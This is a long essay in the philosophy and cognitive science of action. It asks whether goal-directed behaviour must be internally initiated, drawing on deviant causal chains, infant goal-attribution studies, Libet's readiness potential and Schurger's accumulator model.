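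Their emphasis on the power to refrain also changes how we should see the standard experiments. Nachev and Hacker (2015), in their reply to commentaries on *The neural antecedents to voluntary action*, discuss a volunteer who moves his eyes left or right as an arrow directs. He keeps control while he follows the arrows, since he could do something else at any time, so the "externally triggered" condition is voluntary too. Marneweck and Flamand make the related point that instructing someone to act freely is rather paradoxical, and that a person who follows an instruction isn't acting entirely involuntarily.

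Ben-Yami (2014), in *Voluntary action and neural causation*, thinks Nachev and Hacker conceded too much to neuroscience by allowing that an action might turn out to be automatic if some event in the brain always preceded it. He argues that a man who hits the table with his fist does so voluntarily if he would have held back when warned. Something in the man's brain caused the blow, but if someone had given him a good reason beforehand not to strike, neither the blow nor its cause would have occurred. For Ben-Yami, an action is voluntary if the agent can do it, delay it or change it when given a reason or a request, and no discovery about the brain could show otherwise.

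Nachev and Hacker answer that it may be hard to know what someone would have done. They imagine a "contingent automaton", a man who cannot resist a drug in certain surroundings but can take or refuse it elsewhere. Nobody, including the man himself, knows which surroundings have this effect. If he takes the drug on four evenings out of ten, he will seem to have partial control, but he might have none on some evenings and full control on the rest. They present this as a possibility, not as an account of real addiction. It is still a problem for graded accounts, because an intermediate score can come from averaging over cases of no control and full control.

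### Autonomy as information

In *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, Bonicalzi and Haggard keep the idea that voluntary actions come from the agent, but they ask how much the agent contributes instead of whether a cue started the action. An action is more autonomous, in their sense, the more information the agent must produce and the more she must decide for herself. Unlike in a reflex, the information already there isn't enough to determine a voluntary response, so the agent has to supply what is missing.

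Bonicalzi and Haggard compare two versions of a drive home from work. In one, Mary stops at a traffic light and pulls away when it turns green. In the other, the light is broken, and she has to decide when to go by combining several sources of information. She has the same goal and acts voluntarily in both cases, but she contributes more at the broken light, because at the working one she can rely on the signal to know when to press the pedal. They place such cases, along with Aristotle's mixed actions, on a continuum that runs from reflexes to full voluntary action.

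They do not measure the information, but a made-up example shows how one might. A volunteer sits in front of four keys and is equally likely to press any of them. Information theory measures the choice in bits. For n equally likely options,

bits = log₂ n

so a choice among four keys is worth 2 bits, the same as the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. A cue can supply some of these bits and leave the rest to her.

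| Cue | Keys left | Bits from the cue | Bits from the volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the key | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules out two keys | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Says only "press a key" | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The middle row corresponds to the noun that narrows down the choice of verb. The scale also applies to real experiments. Ariani's volunteers chose among three movements, so if they were equally likely to choose each, an uninformative cue left log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of uncertainty about which one they would choose.

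The calculation covers only which key the volunteer presses. When she presses it and whether she presses one at all would need separate calculations. A single score for the action's autonomy would then require adding the results together, and it isn't clear that one bit of free choice about timing should count as much as one bit of free choice about the key.

### Randomness and reasons

The larger problem is that a random choice supplies as much information as a reasoned one. Suppose one volunteer picks a key at random while another works out which key will pay her the most. If each key is equally likely to be the best, both choices supply 2 bits. But to someone who already knows the payoffs, the second volunteer's choice is fully predictable and supplies no information, while the random choice still supplies 2 bits. The missile with a random timer would also score well on this measure.

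The same thing happens at the broken traffic light. Suppose Mary always goes at the first safe gap in the traffic, and the gap is equally likely to come in any of eight seconds. She supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits relative to the light, which carries no information about when to go, but none relative to the traffic, because the gap determines when she goes. A reckless driver who pulls out in one of the eight seconds at random supplies 3 bits relative to either.

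We could avoid this result by measuring only what the official cue leaves open, but then the degree of autonomy would depend on what we choose to call the cue. It seems better to locate Mary's contribution in how she uses information. She has to watch the other cars and the pedestrians, remember who has right of way, and work out from all this when it is safe to go. She couldn't tell from any single thing she sees, even if everything she sees together leaves only one sensible answer.

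Measuring information also misses the power to refrain. Suppose the cue names a key and the volunteer obeys on 99 trials out of 100. The uncertainty about whether she will obey is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

By this measure she contributes almost nothing, because it reflects how often she refuses. But if she could have refused every time, Nachev and Hacker would say that she had two-way control on every trial, since her control depends on what she is able to do.

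Bonicalzi and Haggard's account depends on more than the amount of information. They also hold that voluntary actions result from the flexible integration of many causes, which they call causal vectors. An action with no obvious cue still has causes, such as the agent's goal and her memories of similar situations. The agent's ability to combine these causes and adapt to changes in them distinguishes voluntary behaviour. If Mary wants to ask a speaker a question after a talk, she has to judge when to ask it and how to phrase it, and she may pursue a different goal altogether if a better opportunity arises.

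This distinguishes the two volunteers at the keys. If the third key stops giving a reward, the volunteer who reasons will stop pressing it, but the one who chooses at random will still press it about a quarter of the time. The random volunteer's choices supply plenty of information, but none of it is related to what she wants.

Bonicalzi and Haggard also add control, which they treat as a matter of degree too. Following the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, they say that the more obstacles an agent could meet and still do what she intended, the more control she has. They distinguish control from guiding a movement, which she can do without being aware of what she wants. A hypnotised person may guide her movements well but have little autonomy, because she is following someone else's instructions.

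Flexibility and control make the account more convincing, but they concern what the agent would do if circumstances changed, not how an action starts. In this they are much like the persistence and plasticity that guidance theorists use to identify goal-directed behaviour. Bonicalzi and Haggard also suggest that intentions may matter at stages of an action other than its beginning. So their account began as an attempt to improve on "internally generated", but it no longer gives initiation a special role.

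In a review of the brain basis of volition, Haggard (2019) also lists its features separately. He suggests that acting without an external trigger would require the relevant brain areas to have weak connections from sensory areas, while responding to reasons would require strong connections from circuits for value and reward. For goal-directed action, he lists strong connections with areas involved in planning and monitoring. If he is right, there is no anatomical reason to expect the three features always to vary together.

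### Whether degrees leave a requirement

Something that comes in degrees can still be required. A person needs a certain amount of sleep to drive safely, although no single minute of sleep makes the difference between safe and unsafe driving. Someone who thinks that internal initiation comes in degrees could likewise hold that goal-directed action needs a certain amount of it, but would then have to say how much and why.

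Bonicalzi and Haggard imply that voluntary action requires little internal initiation, since they say only that existing inputs must not be enough to determine what a voluntary agent does. Mary meets this requirement even at the working light, because her own plans help determine whether she goes. The requirement is close to the agent-as-source reading. It excludes reflexes but allows nearly everything people do in response to cues.

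Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, sets a higher minimum. She describes agency as coming in degrees but draws a line at the point where an agent uses her power to form intentions. She puts utilization behaviour, a condition that can follow damage to the frontal lobes, below that line. Patients with the condition use whatever is in front of them. When shown a pair of glasses, they put it on, and when shown a second pair, they put that on over the first. Without such prompts they do very little. They give odd explanations for what they do, for example that they thought it was their duty.

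A patient who puts on the glasses and a driver who goes at a green light both respond to a cue, and both may do so every time. But the driver can fit her response to her plans and the rest of the situation, while the patient seems unable to. We would miss this difference in control if we asked only how much of the action the cue specified.

Researchers who agree that agency comes in degrees can still disagree about where to draw the line for action. Rigato puts absent-minded behaviour, such as leaving one's keys somewhere without noticing, below that line, while Bonicalzi and Haggard count absent-minded pacing as voluntary. Treating agency as a continuum doesn't settle who is right, because they disagree about whether action requires awareness or only guidance.

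The minimum also depends on what it is required for. Rigato discusses patients with anarchic hand syndrome, who cannot control one of their hands. The hand may unbutton a shirt while the patient tries to button it with the other. Nearby objects often trigger these movements, which the patient neither intends nor can stop. The movements fall below any plausible minimum for voluntary action by the patient. But Rigato says they seem goal-directed, and it is hard to see why undoing a row of buttons would need a minimum of autonomy to count as directed at an outcome.

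## Acting towards a goal and reaching one by accident

An anarchic hand that undoes a whole row of buttons probably did not do so by luck. If the hand had merely twitched and caught one button, the button would have come open by accident, even though the twitch also had its cause inside the patient. Those who think goal-directed behaviour must start within the agent might therefore require the right kind of inner cause, though such a cause might still bring about the outcome by accident, and behaviour might be directed at an outcome without one.

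### The climber who lets go

Donald Davidson defended the causal theory of action, but he also raised one of the best known problems for it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. Davidson points out that the climber may never have chosen to let go.

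The cause of this movement is inside the climber, and no outside event has to trigger it at that moment. It is also the kind of cause the theory requires, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and it produces just what he wanted. Yet he drops his companion involuntarily, as someone might drop a plate when startled.

The climber arguably lacked an intention, but *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes a man who has one. Bill hides in a tree to shoot Joe, but his wish to kill Joe makes him so nervous that he trembles, falls out of the tree and accidentally shoots Joe. Bill had a plan and was waiting to carry it out, but he did not control the shot.

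Philosophers call these cases primary deviance, because the movement is not an action at all. In secondary deviance the agent does act, but the way the result happens makes it doubtful whether he brought it about on purpose. Davidson's example is a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

The difficulty doesn't depend on human intentions. A cat on a shelf might become so excited by a mouse below that it slips, lands on the mouse and kills it. The cat's desire for the mouse caused the fall, but the cat did not pounce.

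### Repairs to the causal theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele's solution is to require that forming the intention be the proximate cause of the movement. This excludes the climber, who never forms an intention to let go, and Bill, whose nerves come between his intention and the shot. But other events, such as signals in the spinal cord, come between intention and movement in ordinary actions too. A causalist has to explain why these signals are allowed and an attack of nerves is not. The obvious answer is that an attack of nerves takes away the agent's control, but the theory was supposed to explain control.

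Other causalists, including Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, ask whether the movement is sensitive to the agent's intention and to new information. The unnerved climber's hand would open in the same way if the rope were sticky, or if he noticed that a safety latch still fastened the rope to his hips. A climber letting go on purpose would pull his fingers free in the first case and undo the latch in the second.

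This seems to be the right sort of difference, but it is hard to turn into a definition. Suppose a climber lets go of a rope. If the rope had been sticky, the effort of pulling against it would have given him a cramp that locked his fingers. He wouldn't have adjusted successfully to a sticky rope, but he still let go of this one on purpose. A defender can say that the test should change only the rope and hold the actual workings of his hand fixed, but then we need to know which mechanism produced the movement before we can apply the test.

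Behaviour can be directed at an outcome and still reach it by luck. On Joshua Shepherd's account of control, an agent has more control the more obstacles she could overcome. A beginner at darts who hits the bullseye once in fifty throws has little control over where the dart lands. She aimed at the bullseye, but hit it largely by accident. Her success rate across many circumstances is a good measure of how lucky she was, though it is poor evidence of whether she was aiming. A better test of that would be to move the board and see whether her throws move with it.

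To rule out cases like the wild pigs, Mele and Paul Moser require the outcome to come about roughly as the agent planned. The killer's plan didn't include a stampede. But few plans are very detailed. If the bullet had glanced off a belt buckle and hit the victim's heart, many people would still say that the man killed him intentionally, although he hadn't planned that either. Davidson himself doubted that a definition in causal terms could exclude every deviant case.

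These repairs concern how the movement depends on what the agent is trying to do. None of them requires the movement to start deeper inside the agent or more spontaneously. Bill's trembling comes from within him just as much as a steady pull on the trigger would have.

### Norm and the Martians

If sensitivity is what matters, someone outside the agent might be able to supply it. Mele imagines a man called Norm who is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read this intention in his mind. They paralyse his body and use electrical jolts to move his muscles and joints, so that he climbs the ladder as he meant to. If they detect any sign that Norm is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

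Mele uses the case against Scott Sehon, who holds that we explain an action by giving its goal and that this is not a way of giving its cause. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's book of that name, sets out his account and the dispute. According to Sehon, we judge such explanations by three things:

- whether the agent behaved in a way suited to reaching the goal, given his circumstances and state of mind
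- whether the goal is of value to him
- whether certain counterfactuals are true, in particular that if reaching the goal had required him to do something else, he would have done that, other things being equal

None of these three conditions specifies what caused the behaviour or whether the cause was inside the agent. Norm's climb seems to meet all three, so it is an action on Sehon's account. Mele thinks Norm is not acting, because the Martians control his body.

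Sehon replies that Norm does act. If Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible for what his body did, and Sehon takes this as evidence that the movement was an action. The reviewer objects that we would hold Norm responsible for the squeeze only if we already thought of it as his action.

Sehon also compares Norm with Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a device in the finger that can move it in all the old ways, and another in her brain that detects when she is about to move it. A computer then makes the finger move as she planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements just like her other actions. The reviewer isn't persuaded, and describes a woman called Jaya who needs such a system for her whole body. In the reviewer's view, Jaya acts when she forms the intention to raise her hand, but it is the computer that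 makes the hand go up.

These intuitions are hard to settle as they stand, but it may help to ask what would happen if one of the ladder's rungs were loose. If the Martians only turned each of Norm's changing intentions into movement, he would notice the rung and decide where to put his foot. They would be doing the job of a nerve, and it would be plausible that Norm was climbing the ladder. If they saw the loose rung themselves and moved his foot before he noticed, they would be making the corrections. Mele's description allows either version. In the first, the immediate cause of the movement is outside Norm, which is a reason to doubt that action requires inner production. But the movement still has an inner cause, because the Martians act on an intention that Norm has formed.

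The reviewer therefore has the Martians step in earlier, before Norm has any desire or intention to climb. They know that he is fond of his hat, hates leaving things out of place, and would soon have decided to fetch it. Sehon agrees that in this version Norm doesn't act. Norm would be baffled to find his body walking to the ladder, so saying that he was trying to climb it would not make sense of his behaviour. The reviewer answers that our behaviour often surprises us. Deep in thought about Sehon's book, he finds himself by the kitchen stove, and the smell of fresh cookies explains why he is there.

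In another version, Norm wants to climb the ladder and also wants to clean the garage, but hasn't decided between them when the Martians take over. The reviewer expects Sehon to count this climb as an action and asks why adding one desire should make such a difference. The rest of Norm's character supports fetching the hat in both versions.

Sehon's counterfactual could be true even in the version with no desire. If the hat had been in the garage, the Martians, who are trying to do what Norm would have decided to do, would have walked his body there. The body's movements are therefore directed at getting the hat, and it is no accident that they succeed. But the counterfactual is true because of the Martians, so it doesn't establish that Norm is the one directing the movements.

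### When the goal explains little

A system can also reach a goal without anyone steering it. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, David McFarland questions whether the science of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. He distinguishes three ways an animal or machine can reach a goal.

Goal-achieving behaviour changes once the goal is reached, but the surroundings largely determine whether the animal reaches it. An example would be a woodlouse that wanders until it comes to a damp spot and then stops. In goal-seeking behaviour, the system tends towards a certain state because of how it is built, without representing that state, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. McFarland reserves "goal-directed" for behaviour guided by a representation of the goal, as when a visitor walks through a strange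 town, checking the street names against an address they have in mind.

This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than usual because it requires a representation. It also does not depend on what starts the behaviour. The woodlouse may set off with no outside prompt and still need luck to find the damp spot, while the visitor may be looking for one particular house even if a friend's phone call prompted the trip.

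Jonathan Bennett, who gives the example of a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, draws the line elsewhere. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We might say that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But if one simple mechanism controls all of this, with a nearby fly triggering the tongue and the fly's position setting its direction, Bennett expects a thoughtful person to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

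He turns this reaction into what he calls the unity condition, which says that explaining behaviour by a goal is legitimate only if the goal brings together a class of cases that no single mechanism covers. The thermostat fails because its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, which leaves nothing for the goal of 68 degrees to explain. A predator that runs, climbs, digs and keeps still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, very probably passes. Its movements are alike in that each is likely to get it food. This also lets us predict that it will go after a particular rabbit, even if we don't know how it will do so.

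Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its wants when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett replies that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Peacocke objected that this condition rules out goals for a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answers that such a creature could qualify if it used many kinds of evidence to tell when its one technique would work. If it responded to only one kind of stimulus with only one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that it was pursuing a goal.

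The unity condition comes in degrees, since behaviour may draw on one mechanism, several or thousands. I would also separate it from the question of whether behaviour reaches its goal by accident. Even if only one mechanism aims a chameleon's tongue, the tongue doesn't hit flies by luck, because it would go further left if the fly were further left. So the flick can be directed at the fly in the broad sense without giving us a reason to talk about what the chameleon wants. Making the flick spontaneous would not give us a reason either, just as adding a random timer to a guided missile would not make it an agent.

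### What infants need to see

Psychologists have studied whether infants need to see an object move by itself before they treat it as having a goal, as they should if people's idea of a goal depends on self-starting movement. Such experiments can show what leads us to see goals, but a moving circle does not have a goal just because an infant sees one in it.

The usual method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) reports two experiments. The first found that infants expected an object to approach its goal efficiently at 9 months, but not at 6. The second tested whether the object had to move by itself. A later chapter, *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007), describes the display.

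1. An object flew in from outside the screen, so infants couldn't see what had started it. It followed a smooth arc, as if only gravity were acting on it, and landed beside a stationary target.
2. An obstacle stood in the way. Its height changed from trial to trial, and the arc changed with it, so that the object always just cleared the top.
3. After infants had grown bored with this, the experimenters removed the obstacle. The object then took either its familiar arc or a new, straight path to the target.

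Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the familiar arc, which was now a needless detour, than at the straight path. If they had responded only to novelty, they should have looked longer at the straight path. In a control condition, the obstacle hung in the air and left the straight path open from the start. The arc still varied with the obstacle's height but was not the efficient route, and infants formed no clear expectation. Csibra and colleagues' third experiment ruled out the possibility that infants had carried over the idea of an agent from one object to another.

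Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) found, in *Young Infants’ Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, that infants of 5 to 6.5 months treat a new box as inert unless they clearly see it move by itself. For example, they were surprised when an inert box reversed direction on its own, but not when a self-propelled one did. This is some evidence against the idea that infants assume an object moves by itself unless they see something push it.

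Biro and colleagues tested the point more directly by showing infants the push that started the movement. A yellow circle hit a small red one, which immediately flew over an obstacle to a large blue circle. The 42 infants, all about 12 months old, again looked longer at the familiar arc once the obstacle was gone. They still expected the red circle to take an efficient route, even though they had seen another object set it moving.

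This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, infants may have treated the yellow circle as the agent, as we would treat someone who throws a ball harder to clear a higher fence. They would then expect a straight path without attributing any goal to the red circle. Second, they may not have seen the push as the cause of the movement. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) built on the finding that infants look longer when a furry, self-moving object turns out to be hollow than when a hand has moved a similar object. When one object launched another, 10-month-olds looked longer at a hollow, furry object that had been hit than at a hollow, plain box that had hit another object, so they apparently did not attribute the launched object's movement to the contact.

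Biro and colleagues' other experiment suggests that 12-month-olds notice the difference. They showed 83 infants a red circle moving straight to a blue one. There was no obstacle, so the red circle never adjusted its path in a way that could reveal a goal. For half the infants, it moved as soon as a yellow circle hit it. For the rest, it moved half a second after the hit, which made it seem to move by itself. All the infants then saw three tests, in which the red circle jumped over a new obstacle, bumped into it, or hopped over empty space.

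Infants who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three tests. Those who had seen the delayed launch looked longer at the pointless hop, though only in two of the six test orders. They showed no preference between jumping and bumping, which the experimenters had not predicted. Biro and colleagues later suggested that the infants were undecided about whether the red circle's goal was to reach the blue circle or to get away from the yellow one. The red circle still moves away from the yellow one when it bumps into the obstacle.

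They supported this with a strong correlation, 0.825, between two differences in looking time, hop minus jump and hop minus bump. But both scores contain the same hopping time, so they would tend to rise and fall together anyway. If the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable, with variance σ², the correlation would already be

σ² / (√(2σ²) × √(2σ²)) = 0.5

The safer conclusion is that self-starting movement makes infants somewhat more likely to see a goal when they have little else to go on.

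*Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) addresses a disagreement over whether infants first learn about goals from people or whether features such as self-propulsion activate a specialised system for reasoning about goals. Luo and Baillargeon showed 5-month-olds a box that moved by itself to one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the infants looked longer when the box went to the other object than when it followed the first one to its new position. This is evidence that infants can attribute goals to things that aren't human. It doesn't show that self-propulsion is necessary for this, because the box moved by itself in both cases.

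The choice between objects also seems to have mattered. Infants showed no such preference when the box approached an object that stood alone at first and a second object appeared only later. The box was just as self-propelled, but it had never approached one object when another was available. Two studies of infants around 6 months old, which Biro and colleagues review, fit this pattern. In the first, infants didn't attribute a goal to a self-propelled box that always went around an obstacle the same way. In the second, Csibra repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes went left and sometimes right, and infants did attribute a goal to it.

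Within days of birth, infants turn towards shapes that move by themselves, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review. But *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* (2013) finds that infant studies consistently show that simple self-initiated motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute goals. It adds that this evidence has attracted little notice because much of it comes from control conditions.

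*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) also supports the preference for efficient routes. In that study, 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer when a character took a needless detour to an object. The Bayes factor was about 324, so the data were about 324 times as likely if infants expected the direct route as if they had no such expectation. The study did not vary what set the character moving, so it supports the method more than either side of the disagreement about self-propulsion.

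### Tests for a lucky success

Infants in these experiments seem to use much the same test as Sehon. They look at what the object does when its circumstances change. We can put the idea more exactly by letting s stand for the circumstances, r(s) for the behaviour that would bring about the outcome in those circumstances, and b(s) for what the agent would do in them. In the actual circumstances, s₀, an accidental success and a directed one look the same:

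b(s₀) = r(s₀)

If the behaviour is directed at the outcome, b(s) should also equal r(s), or come close to it, in a suitable range of other circumstances. The beginner at darts comes close, since she would throw in a different direction if the board were moved, even though few of her throws hit the bullseye. The table applies the test to some other cases.

| Case | Immediate cause of the movement | If circumstances were different | Does the behaviour adjust? |
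|---|---|---|---|
| The unnerved climber | Inside him | A latch still holds the rope | No, his hand opens in the same way |
| A climber who lets go on purpose | Inside him | A latch still holds the rope | Yes, he undoes the latch |
| Bill in the tree | Inside him | Joe stands further to the left | No, Bill falls in the same way |
| Norm and the Martians | Outside him | The hat is in the garage | Yes, his body goes to the garage |
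| The launched red circle | Outside it | The obstacle is higher | Yes, its path is higher |

Whether behaviour adjusts doesn't depend on whether its immediate cause is inside or outside the agent. Both climbers' movements have inner causes, but only one climber's movements adjust. Norm's movements and the red circle's have outside causes, and both adjust. The test is about what the agent would do in other circumstances, and it would give the same results if a whistle had started all these movements.

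One question this leaves open is which goal the behaviour has when it would serve several. Guido Löhrer and Sehon suggest changing one possible reason at a time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. Suppose she would still have eaten it if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy. Then she ate it for her health.

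The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that facts about what an agent would have done are enough to determine the agent's goal. Joe turns up his radio, perhaps to annoy his wife or perhaps to scare the cat. He would still have turned it up if his wife had been out, which suggests that he meant to scare the cat. But he might have done it to annoy her, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out. The reviewer concludes that the counterfactuals depend on Joe's reasons, so they can't determine which reason he acted on.

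A causalist would say that Joe's goal depends on which desire caused him to turn the knob. This brings back the problem of deviant causes, because the desire to annoy his wife might have made his hand jerk. In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) called this dispute a stalemate because causalists cannot define deviance in purely causal terms and their opponents have trouble handling counterfactual situations. Neither difficulty concerns whether something outside Joe triggered his action, such as a song he knew his wife disliked coming on.

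The other open question is whose goal it is. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) introduces conditions that mention an inner source only at this point. O'Brien accepts that bees behave purposefully when they fly to nectar. She imagines a bee that keeps flying towards nectar whatever evidence it has that a barrier will stop it, and suggests that an intentional agent must be more flexible than this. Wants or something like them would help, because they could lose their force when the agent learned that it couldn't get what it wanted. They would also give the agent an inner source of behaviour.

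But O'Brien thinks this independence is slight if biology or a designer supplied the wants and the surroundings switch them on and off. Such a creature would be a "site" of causal processes rather than their source. Adding chance doesn't clearly help, since a computer with an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a want its designer gave it may still not control what it does. These are conditions for being an intentional agent, and the bee can fail them while still flying towards the nectar.

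## Whether actions start with a single trigger or build up gradually

To tell whether an action was initiated inside the agent, we need to know what initiated it. This is easy for a knee jerk, because the kick follows a tap that comes at a definite moment. No comparable stimulus sets off the movement when someone presses a button at will. If her brain activity rises slowly for a second or more beforehand, we could say that the action started at the first sign of the rise, when she could no longer stop, or when her muscles contracted. Different things may be happening at each of these times, and if the rise has no clear beginning, it is hard to sort actions by what began them.

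### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded the electrical activity of volunteers' brains through the scalp while the volunteers moved at irregular intervals of roughly 15 to 25 seconds. The signal before a single movement is very hard to see among the brain's other activity, so Kornhuber and Deecke lined up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaged the activity that came before it. The average showed a slow rise in negative voltage that began a second or more before the movement. They called it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential, and took it as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement.

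In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet used the readiness potential to study when people become aware of wanting to move. His volunteers watched a dot circling a clock face, moved a wrist whenever they liked, and then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that the readiness potential began about 1.5 seconds or more before the movement when Libet asked volunteers to plan when to act, and 0.5 to 1 second before it when he asked them to act spontaneously. Even for spontaneous movements, it began at least 0.3 seconds before the reported urge.

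Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, though he thought the person could still veto it. If he was right, a voluntary action has a definite beginning inside the agent, at the start of the readiness potential.

One objection to this is that it is hard to time a feeling by watching a moving dot. When Libet tested his volunteers' accuracy with a touch on the skin, they were off by only about 50 milliseconds, which is small compared with the gap he found. But an urge may start less abruptly than a touch, which would make it harder to time.

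Averaging causes another problem. Suppose the rise takes one second on some trials and 0.3 seconds on the rest. The average will begin to rise one second before the movement, so its starting point reflects the trials where the rise began earliest rather than the typical trial. The average also includes only stretches of recording that ended in a movement, so it doesn't show how often the same rise occurs without one.

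It is also unclear what the readiness potential indicates. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review, quotes research in which its size didn't depend significantly on whether people moved, which suggests that it also accompanies decisions without movement. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, some recent experiments seem to show that it precedes arbitrary choices but not more deliberate ones. If so, it can't mark the start of voluntary actions in general.

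### A threshold and some noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the readiness potential without assuming that the brain has already decided anything when the potential begins to rise. They adapted a model that psychologists use to explain how people judge what they see. According to that model, a driver who is unsure whether a dark shape in the fog is a car accumulates small pieces of evidence and reacts when the total reaches a threshold.

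Participants in Libet's task get no such evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain still uses the same kind of process, and that random fluctuations in brain activity largely determine when the movement happens.

Let x be the level of activity. In each short time step, Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

- I is a constant push towards moving, which Schurger and colleagues set at 0.11. It is there because the volunteer knows that she is supposed to press the button at some point.
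- kx is a leak. Activity drains away in proportion to how much there is, at a rate k of 0.5 per second.
- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step, that is as likely to be negative as positive. The constant c, which is 0.1, sets the size of this noise.
- When x reaches a threshold of 0.298, the brain commits itself to moving, and the press follows about 150 milliseconds later.

Schurger and colleagues simulated the process in steps of a thousandth of a second. In the first step, the push adds 0.00011 to x, while the noise typically moves x up or down by about 0.003, nearly thirty times as much. But the push always goes the same way, while the noise largely cancels itself out over many steps. If we ignore the leak, the push adds 0.11 over a full second, and the noise typically shifts x up or down by about 0.1.

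The push can't produce a movement by itself. Without noise, x would stop rising when the leak balanced the push, at

x = I / k = 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22

The value of x settles around 0.22, below the threshold. Noise then makes it fluctuate with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), or 0.1. The threshold is only about 0.8 standard deviations above 0.22, so a fluctuation large enough to reach it usually occurs within seconds.

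Averaging backwards from the crossing produces a slow rise. Similarly, suppose we took every day on which the temperature in a town passed 30 degrees and averaged the temperatures on the days before. The average would climb towards the chosen day, because hot days tend to follow warm ones. This wouldn't show that something at the start of the climb had made the heat inevitable, because we would have left out other warm spells that never reached 30 degrees.

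The model behaves in the same way. If we take all the moments at which x is at the threshold after it has settled, its average value s seconds earlier is

0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s)

| Seconds before reaching the threshold | Average activity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 |
| 0 | 0.298 |

The average rises faster and faster over several seconds, although nothing happened four seconds earlier to start it. If the process continued past the threshold, the average would fall in a mirror image of the rise. In the full model, a movement follows the first threshold crossing, which makes the rise steeper than in this table, so Schurger and colleagues relied on simulations.

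The model's push, leak and threshold were chosen to match how long volunteers waited before pressing, and the same values were then used to predict the readiness potential. The prediction accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average recording from 14 volunteers between 3 seconds and 150 milliseconds before the press. This is better evidence for the model than fitting the curve directly would have been, particularly as nearby values gave a worse fit.

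Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction. Volunteers repeated Libet's task, but on some trials a click at a random moment told them to press as fast as possible. If activity fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the response should then be quicker. In the half second before the click, the voltage was already more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third.

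The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. If they were about to press anyway, they said "coincidence", and Schurger and colleagues discarded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. So a slow rise can come before a movement triggered by an outside sound, and doesn't show that the movement was self-initiated.

On this model, the decision to move comes when x crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Schurger and colleagues' volunteers reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, so the gap that Libet found disappears. However, nothing in the model corresponds to an urge, so it doesn't predict this agreement.

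### Crayfish

In 2010, Kagaya and Takahata reported that nerve activity in crayfish builds up before the animals spontaneously start to walk, so the build-up isn't limited to people who have been asked to move for no particular reason. Schurger and colleagues compare the crayfish build-up, which lasts a second or two, with the human readiness potential.

They suggest that people and crayfish share this build-up because spontaneous nerve activity drifts in similar ways across the animal kingdom. If this drift partly determines when a crayfish sets off in search of food, the average activity before its first step should rise. But the average would rise in much the same way if the crayfish spent a second or two preparing to walk. The recordings are therefore better evidence that build-up is widespread than that drift causes it.

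### An early decision or a late one

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that the case for a late decision is weaker than many summaries suggest. Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations in the model and shown that they produce the readiness potential. Researchers infer these fluctuations from averages over many trials, and a different process could produce the same averages.

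To show this, Bogler and colleagues used a model in which chance plays a part only at the start of each trial. The model draws a random starting level and a random speed, and activity then changes at that constant speed, so the time of the movement is fixed from the start. The simulation produced a distribution of waiting times with the typical shape and also fitted the readiness potential well.

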